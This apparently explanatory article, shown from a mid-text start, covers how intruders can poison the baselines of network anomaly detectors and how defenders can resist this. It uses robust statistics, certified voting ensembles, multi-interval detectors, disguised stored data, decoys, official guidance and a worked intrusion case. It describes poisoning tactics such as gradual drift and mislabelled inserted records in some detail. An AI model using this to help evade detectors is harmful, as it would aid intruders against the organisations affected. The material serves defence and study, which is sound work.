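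If the intruder steals on half the days, the robust baseline is worse than the ordinary one. The median is halfway between normal days and days with a theft, and the measure of spread is half the size of the theft. For a theft of *d* MB, the alarm level is about 50 + 2.7*d*, well above the 50 + *d* that the computer uploads on a typical day with a theft. If the intruder steals every day, the median rises to that typical upload.

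Robust statistics protect shared baselines much better than individual ones, because an attacker who controls a computer can easily be active on it on half the days. Robust statistics are also harder to use with many measurements at once. Masakuna and colleagues note that robust estimates of how measurements vary together are slow to compute and poorly suited to complex network data.

### Votes with a guarantee

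The defences described so far have been tested against particular attacks, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given decision.

The simplest kind of resistant method resembles Cretu and colleagues' vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a method by Levine and Feizi that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has all the classifiers vote on each new connection. A false label can affect only the classifier trained on the part that contains it.

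Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers classify a connection as an attack and 30 classify it as harmless. An attacker who changes 19 labels can switch at most 19 votes, which leaves a majority of 51 to 49. Changing any 19 labels therefore cannot change the result, however much the attacker knows. The guarantee also covers attacks aimed at one future intrusion, which the test of each record's impact misses. A similar argument applies to inserted records, as long as adding one doesn't move others between parts.

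The limit is a number of records, so its usefulness depends on how many the attacker can supply. Spelter and colleagues reported backdoors with ten poisoned records per million. Ten inserted records could switch at most ten of the 100 votes, too few to overturn the 70–30 verdict. But the outsider in Severi and colleagues' experiments poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 1,000 records per million, which is enough to put some in every classifier's training data. The proof gives no guarantee in that case, although the attack might still fail.

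Dividing the data also weakens each classifier. CIC-UNSW-NB15 contains only 2,102 shellcode attacks, so if a defender divided the dataset into 100 parts, each classifier would learn from about 21 such attacks. Using fewer parts would give each classifier more examples but reduce the number of poisoned records the vote can withstand.

Other researchers try to certify a single model, which avoids dividing the data but is much harder to compute. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that finding how many false labels it takes to change one chosen prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for standard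 training procedures under its stated assumptions. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) acknowledges that voting methods work with larger models than its own approach.

This research concerns machine learning in general rather than network defence, where the problem is more basic. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) observes that intrusion detectors trained without labels generally assume that their training data is entirely clean, even though the traffic often comes from routers already in use.

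### Slower learning and longer memory

A vote or a median needs an honest majority, so neither works if an attacker controls every new record. The remaining option is to limit how far the baseline can move. Kloft and Laskov's method does this by resetting the detector to a safe starting point when false alarms exceed a cap.

Muller, Lancrenon and colleagues (2018) show in *A Training-Resistant Anomaly Detection System* that some limit is necessary, because a detector with an alarm level three standard deviations above a moving average never flags a steady increase. Suppose uploads have grown by the same amount, or step, every day for 30 days. The next day's total is 15.5 steps above the average, but the alarm level is 26 steps above it, whether a step is 1 MB or 100 MB. A median-based baseline has an even higher alarm level, 33 steps above the median. The attacker has to start with small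 steps, but can increase them later.

Slower updates or a longer memory would delay this attack but would make the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes, as Kloft and Laskov also found. Muller and colleagues instead run several copies of the same detector, each updated at a different interval.

Each copy divides the possible data rates between two machines into 50 cells. Every measurement adds weight to its cell, and the weight fades with time. A group of neighbouring cells with enough weight forms a cluster, which represents a familiar type of behaviour. At each update, the detector recomputes the clusters and raises an alert if a new one has appeared.

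A sudden flood creates a new cluster and sets off an alert. During gradual poisoning, the existing cluster first stretches towards higher rates and may later split in two, and the detector treats both as ordinary changes. But a copy that missed the intermediate stages finds a cluster where there was none before. Each copy therefore has an interval twice as long as the previous one's, from ten minutes for the first to 228 days for the sixteenth.

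Muller and colleagues tested this by repeating 18 hours of traffic from industrial control equipment to fill a year, then adding artificial traffic that slowly increased. Only the three copies with the longest update intervals, 57, 114 and 228 days, detected the attack. However, a copy that updates every 57 days can leave an attacker undisturbed for almost two months after the change becomes visible.

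The results also depended on how quickly the detector forgot old data. With a seven-day memory, meaning that data older than seven days had at most 1% of the total weight, it raised no false alarms on the repeated traffic and caught the attack. With a 30-day memory, it took almost a year to catch the attack. With a one-day memory, it raised false alarms, probably because it forgot too much of the working day overnight. A long memory can delay detection of gradual poisoning because the old cluster takes longer to fade and the new behaviour remains connected to it.

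A more careful attacker can avoid creating a new cluster by repeatedly sending traffic at every rate between the normal rate and the one planned for the attack. The original cluster then grows to include the attack. Muller and colleagues add a second detector that monitors the size of the largest cluster. This size varied by no more than three cells in normal traffic, and the second detector detected the increase during the attack.

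The test doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on a real network, because a year of repeated traffic contains no legitimate long-term change. A copy that compares behaviour 57 days apart would also detect changes caused by a new file server, a software update or a move to another office. A long interval also can't expose an intruder who was active before the first update and never changed behaviour.

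### Disguising the stored data

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a defence against an attacker who breaks into the database where the defender stores training data. The defence changes each record with a secret, reversible calculation before storing it, and reverses the calculation just before training. The reversal restores legitimate records to their original values but distorts any record the attacker added without knowing about the calculation.

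In one example, the defender doubles the duration of each connection and divides its number of bytes by ten. An attacker who wants the detector to accept two-second connections carrying 240 bytes inserts such a record with a harmless label. When the defender reverses the changes for training, the record becomes a one-second connection with 2,400 bytes, so the detector doesn't learn to accept the planned traffic.

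The researchers tested the defence with a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on a public dataset of more than 20 million connections, including traffic from seven families of botnet (groups of infected computers under an attacker's control). To imitate a new version of the malware, they slightly increased the duration, bytes and packets of known malicious connections, then labelled the altered connections as harmless and added them to the training data. All three classifiers became much worse at detecting the new version. The secret calculation greatly reduced this effect.

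The defence works only if the attacker doesn't realise it exists. Someone who can read the database could make one connection of known length and size, find its stored record and work out both factors. A more complicated calculation would make this harder, but the defender would still train on a distorted version of the false record. A cryptographic checksum with a secret key would show whether the defender's software wrote a record, so the defender could reject the false one.

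Neither measure stops an attacker who poisons the data by sending traffic, because the defender's own sensors record that traffic and it goes through the calculation like any other data. They therefore don't help against gradual poisoning or an established intruder whose activity the sensors record accurately.

### What resistance costs

A detector can't always distinguish an attack from a legitimate change, because the two may produce identical records. Suppose the office computer starts using a new backup service, and its uploads rise permanently from 50 MB to 110 MB a day. If both baselines use a 30-day window that includes every day, the one based on the mean and standard deviation typically raises alarms for three days before adjusting, and the median-based one for nine. It takes more days of unusual activity to change the median-based baseline's alarm level, which makes it harder to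 poison but also causes the extra alarms.

A change that affects only a minority of days can cause false alarms indefinitely in a median-based detector. If the backup runs only on Fridays, it affects one working day in five. The median-based alarm level is then about 95 MB, so the detector flags nearly every Friday. The ordinary baseline's alarm level is 140 MB, so it almost never flags a Friday, but it would also miss a thief who took 60 MB every Friday.

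Defences for other kinds of detector have similar drawbacks. Nelson and colleagues tried to protect SpamBayes by recalculating its thresholds from the training data. The filter stopped classifying legitimate email as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training messages. Apruzzese and colleagues removed the measurements that an attacker could easily change, which were a connection's duration, bytes and packets. Attackers could no longer hide an attack by altering those measurements, but the classifiers became too inaccurate to use even when nobody was attacking them.

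Making a detector resistant to poisoned data doesn't always make it worse. Voting reduced PAYL's false alarm rate on the mailing-list server from 64% to 2.4%, because PAYL had learned a misleading pattern for packets of one length from the uncleaned data. ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the standard method on clean backbone traffic. Cleaning helps most when the unwanted records differ from normal activity, because removing them also improves the detector's description of normal activity.

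How much resistance is practical therefore depends on how often honest behaviour changes. Muller and colleagues suggest that a detector for industrial equipment could keep up to three months of data, but one for a home network only several days. An industrial controller that repeats the same tasks for years can have a strict baseline that updates slowly, with few false alarms. On a developer's laptop, where new programs and destinations are routine, the same baseline would raise alarms constantly, and staff would have to loosen it or ignore it.

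## What can be done when the history itself cannot be trusted?

Robust learning methods need either mostly clean data or a clean starting point, and an intruder who has been in the network for years can leave the defender with neither.

Suppose an office computer has uploaded about 110 MB a day for as long as anyone has kept records. About 60 MB of that might be going to a paid backup service, or an intruder might be sending it to a rented server. If the sizes, times and kinds of destination are the same, the records will be identical, and a program that uses only those records will be as likely to flag the backup as the intruder. A better algorithm or another year of data doesn't change this. The defender needs outside evidence, such as an invoice from the backup company or a report that names the rented server.

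NIST describes a similar result for backdoors, which nobody can distinguish from natural features of the data without making assumptions about the attack. One method assumes that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data, then removes the training examples responsible for it. That assumption may often be right, but nobody can confirm it from the data.

Some software lets defenders set the share of training data they assume is contaminated. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide from the developers of an open detection system, advises defenders to assume that some of the training data is contaminated, typically 1–5%. Its example sets an isolation forest to 3%, which makes the program treat the most unusual 3% of the training records as outliers. Out of 100,000 records, it will pick 3,000 whether 20,000 are malicious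 or none are, and those 3,000 may not include an intruder's daily routine.

### Before learning starts

The obvious precaution is to look for intruders before training the model. Abstractions Lab recommends training on periods known to be clean and leaving out machines where an attacker may be present. To find those machines, investigators can search for programs and addresses that other victims have reported, or ask account owners whether they recognise the logins on their accounts. Both methods use information from outside the baseline. Xiao and colleagues found their long-established intruder through manual investigation and hand-written rules for detecting malicious behaviour.

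A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that an intruder is present but does not rule it out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is present, and the search would find 70% of such intruders. After a clean result, the chance is 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. A second search that is equally good and independent of the first would reduce it to about 1%. Running the same tool again would hardly help, because it would probably miss the same intruder. These percentages are invented, and a defender rarely knows the real ones.

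Another option is to specify what the system is allowed to do instead of learning its normal behaviour from past data. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, note that many detection tools already look for settings or readings outside a specification. They tested four commercial products, one at a time, in a laboratory with two robot arms and a simulated chemical plant. Some of their test scenarios can be judged without any history. Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment, has a fixed set of numbered commands, so a command with an undefined number is wrong even if a controller has received it every day for years. The same is true of a temperature above a specified limit.

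A written rule can also catch an employee who copies customer records every Friday, but not a database administrator who misuses access that the job requires. Offices are much harder to specify than factories, and the people writing the rules may be tempted to save time by watching the network for a month and permitting whatever they see, which would include the activity of any intruder already there.

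The defender could instead reinstall a machine from trusted software and then learn its behaviour. McCarthy and colleagues could restore the computers that ran their robots to a known-good state, which reduced the risk that leftovers from one experiment would affect the next. This approach requires installation files from before the intrusion or from the supplier. The organisation also has to change passwords, because reinstalling a computer does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

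The first days after reinstallation are a poor sample of normal work, since the machine is downloading updates and copying files back. Abstractions Lab suggests "digital clean room" exercises, in which the defender temporarily locks systems down to record a clean baseline. But people can't do all their usual work on a locked-down system, so the baseline will lack some normal activity, which the detector may later flag as abnormal.

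Reinstallation is also useful as a test. The defender can record a machine's regular connections, reinstall only approved software, and see which connections stop. Any stopped connection that nobody misses deserves investigation.

### While the detector learns

Comparing a machine with its peers avoids relying on the machine's own past, but the defender should not choose the peers using the same records of behaviour. Suppose ten of 200 sales computers upload 110 MB a day and the rest upload 50 MB. If the defender uses the staff list to group them by job, the alarm level is about 102 MB and the ten usually stand out. If a program groups machines by similar behaviour, it may put the ten in their own group, where 110 MB is normal.

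Basing the group's alarm level on medians also helps. Two compromised computers in a group of 20 usually went undetected at the ordinary alarm level, but a median-based level would catch both.

Abstractions Lab also recommends running signature rules and two kinds of anomaly detector side by side, because an attacker would have to evade all three at once. The protection this gives depends on how independently the three fail. If each missed 30% of intrusions independently, all three would miss only 2.7%. But if both anomaly detectors learned from the same contaminated history, they might both accept the intruder. Only the signature rules could then catch the intrusion, so the miss rate would return to 30%, and adding a third detector trained on the same history would not lower it.

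Adding independent sensors helps more than adding algorithms. In the guide's example, an attacker falsifies the logs on a computer but cannot alter the network's traffic records, so the two disagree. This check catches intruders who tamper with logs, but it would miss most of the intruders in the upload examples, because every sensor would record their activity accurately.

A defender can also test a baseline by injecting simulated anomalies and checking that the detector finds them, as the guide recommends. On a clean machine with an alarm level of 80 MB, a test upload of 60 MB brings the day's total to about 110 MB and sets off an alarm. On a machine where an intruder stole 60 MB on two-thirds of the learning days, the alarm level is 180 MB and the same test goes undetected. A missed test may have an innocent cause, such as large files that the owner sends legitimately, but it helps the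 defender decide which machines to examine first. The test data must also stay out of the baseline, or the detector will learn to treat the simulated anomalies as normal.

### Keeping what the model learned from

New evidence often arrives after training, for instance when another victim publishes the address of an intruder's server. The defender can use this evidence to correct the baseline, but only if the training data still exist. In 2017 Frincke warned that an organisation that throws the data away cannot later find out what was built into its system.

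A simple baseline is easy to correct. The defender subtracts the traffic to the intruder's server from each day's total and recomputes the baseline. Daily totals of 110 MB become 50 MB, and the alarm level falls from 140 MB to 80 MB. This requires the original connection records, because daily totals don't show where the traffic went.

Neural networks don't allow such a subtraction, so researchers have developed methods that work backwards from an error. NIST calls this poison forensics and presents it as a supplement to other defences, which don't always withstand new attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two existing methods that start from an input the finished model misclassified. One, also called Poison Forensics, repeatedly clusters and prunes the training examples until it identifies those that caused the error. The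 other, GAS, estimates how much each labelled example influenced the decision.

The same study found that both methods perform worse when the training data are unbalanced, as intrusion data usually are. Both methods also need at least one known misclassification, so they can help explain a missed intrusion but not discover the first one.

The study's own method, FLForensics, is for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without handing over their data. The server has no training data to examine, so it stores the shared model and each participant's updates at selected points during training, and later uses them to trace which participants poisoned the model. An organisation that takes part therefore depends on the server's operator to keep those copies.

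Storing the records need not be expensive. Canale's simulated company would log about 303 million events in two years. If each event took 500 bytes, that would be roughly 150 GB, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the records show where employees went online and when they worked. They would also help an intruder who stole them. The defender could store them apart from the main network and let very few people read them.

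The records also have to be the ones the model used. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a database that users can add to but cannot secretly change. Cryptographic signatures show who made each revision. Before every training run, the software should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the operators should stop and audit the data. Like checksums, these measures expose only tampering, so an accurate sensor record of a theft still gets a valid signature.

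The defender should keep old versions of the model too, along with their settings and any exceptions that staff added. Abstractions Lab recommends version control that allows a return to an earlier model. This works if the earlier model predates the intruder. After a long intrusion, every version from the past year may have been trained on the intruder's activity.

### What happens at each rebuild

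The US Defense Department requires its administrators to keep baselines up to date. STIG Viewer's *Products collecting baselines for anomaly-based detection must have their baselines rebuilt* (2024) reproduces the rule, which applies when traffic patterns are about to change significantly or when mission requirements change, such as the level of readiness for cyber attack. An inspector asks the administrator whether the network uses anomaly detection and, if so, whether staff rebuild its baselines periodically. If they don't, the inspector records a low-severity failure. The rule has no step for checking that the new data are clean.

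Rebuilding the baseline makes sense when a network has changed, but it also opens a new learning period. Suppose a defender rebuilds every 90 days, using 14 days of data each time. A ten-day intrusion that starts at a random time has a 27% chance of overlapping with a learning period, since (14 + 10)/90 is about 0.27. One that lasts 76 days or more is certain to overlap. With annual rebuilds, the chance for the ten-day intrusion falls to about 7%, but the baseline may be badly out of date by the end of the year.

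A fixed schedule also lets an attacker plan when to act. The NSA guidance describes this problem for public data sets. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can insert false text shortly before a copy is made, too late for editors to correct it. The guidance recommends random timing, or a delay that forces the attacker to keep control of the text for longer.

The same idea would work for a baseline. An intruder who is active for five days can fill 36% of a fixed 14-day learning period, but would supply, on average, under 6% of 14 days drawn at random from the previous 90. Random sampling does not help against an intruder who has been active for all 90 days.

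The defender can keep the old detector running while the new one learns, then compare them before switching over. Abstractions Lab recommends freezing updates when a baseline drifts strangely and having an analyst approve significant changes. It suggests, for example, raising an alert when an important feature shifts by more than 20%. If each daily update is compared only with the previous one, this threshold would miss an attacker who raises average uploads by 1% a day, even though the average would grow from 50 MB to about 1,900 MB in a year. A comparison with a fixed, approved baseline would raise the alert on the nineteenth day.

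Like Muller and colleagues' detectors, this comparison misses an intruder who never changes behaviour, and the agreement between the two baselines may reassure the analyst.

### Decoys and hidden copies

A decoy can be useful even when the history is contaminated, because the defender decides in advance that nobody should normally use it. Honeypots, the decoy machines that supplied suspicious traffic to Polygraph, are one example. A defender can also create an account that nobody uses, a password that opens nothing or a document that no employee needs. Any use of a decoy deserves attention, even if it has happened every week for two years. Backup programs and search indexers may open decoy files harmlessly, so the defender has to exempt them, and an intruder who takes over an exempt program can open the files without raising an alarm.

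How often a decoy works depends on how the intruder behaves. If 100 of the 10,000 documents on a shared drive are decoys and an intruder opens 200 documents at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. But an established intruder may already know which documents are worth reading, in which case the chance could be close to zero. These figures are calculated rather than measured on real intruders, who might also recognise a badly made decoy. New decoys seem most useful when something forces the intruder to explore again, such as a password change or a move to new servers.

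Decoy data can also help against people with legitimate access. A company might add an invented customer to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Every authorised export of the whole database includes this record, so finding it in an employee's export does not prove theft. If somebody later writes to the address, the company knows that a copy has left its control.

Deception can also protect the defender's own records. If the defender secretly keeps a second copy of one log entry in ten, an intruder who alters 20 entries without knowing which were copied has only a 12% chance of avoiding all the copied ones. A hidden sensor that measures traffic a second time works on the same principle. Like signed databases, these methods make falsification risky but have no effect on an intruder who leaves the records alone.

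### What official guidance covers

NIST's 2025 taxonomy recognises the limits of sanitisation and the risks of retraining. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and recommends access controls, data validation and proof of where data came from. But it defines poisoning as an attack on training, which leaves out an intruder whose activity ends up in the detector's training data by accident.

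The NSA guidance covers three risks: data from suppliers, deliberate changes to data, and drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. It tells organisations to clean the data before every training run and to use anomaly detection to find suspicious records. Using anomaly detection to clean a network baseline is partly circular, because a detector trained on the same network may already classify the intruder's activity as normal.

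The guidance's advice on telling drift from attack is a bigger problem. It treats gradual changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. That may be true of most changes, but a gradual poisoner deliberately imitates drift. A team that followed the advice would tend to accept the poisoned data and investigate harmless abrupt changes, such as a new file server. The guidance mentions insiders as people who might modify stored data, but it gives no advice on malicious activity that an organisation's records had accurately captured before learning began.

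The 2025 document seems to have no direct successor in 2026. On 1 May the US agencies and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, this newer guidance concerns AI agents, which are systems that use language models to make decisions and act on their own. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a preview of a February 2027 conference, still relies on the 2025 document for its account of data security.

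GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, offers 16 policy options in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). One is to keep a fallback for critical security functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case an AI system fails. Another is to check the output of AI security tools before and during deployment. A fallback that never learned from the network would still work after the defender lost confidence in a detector that did, although neither option is specifically about contaminated baselines.

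### A company finds a two-year-old intrusion

Suppose a company has 200 office computers, each of which should upload about 50 MB a day. A supplier warns the company that criminals control a certain outside server. The company searches its three years of connection records and finds that six of the ten computers in its finance department have been sending that server 60 MB every day for two years. The intrusion began no later than the first of these connections, but the intruder may have arrived earlier and used another address.

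The company first copies its records, models and settings to separate storage, because the detector's 30-day window discards the oldest day of evidence every night. It suspends retraining and switches off any automatic repair that could reinstall the intruder's programs. Restoring an earlier model is of little use, since the last version from before the first connection is two years old and doesn't fit the software the department now runs.

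While the baselines are unreliable, the company writes a rule that flags any contact with the known server. It also compares uploads across all 200 computers, which gives an alarm level of about 96 MB, low enough to find other machines with large unexplained uploads. Comparing computers only within the finance department would raise the level to about 187 MB, because most of the machines there are compromised. Staff then reinstall the six computers from the supplier's files, change every password and leave a few decoy passwords behind. If somebody tries one, the intruder probably still has access.

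Next, the company removes all traffic to the known server from its records and recomputes the six baselines. It then compares each corrected baseline with the computer's traffic in the weeks after reinstallation. For five of the computers, both are about 50 MB a day. For the sixth, the corrected baseline is 70 MB a day, but the reinstalled machine sends only 50 MB. The extra 20 MB may have come from a file-sharing program that the owner no longer uses, or gone to a second server that nobody has reported. The company leaves that computer's old records out of the baseline and looks up where the 20 MB went.
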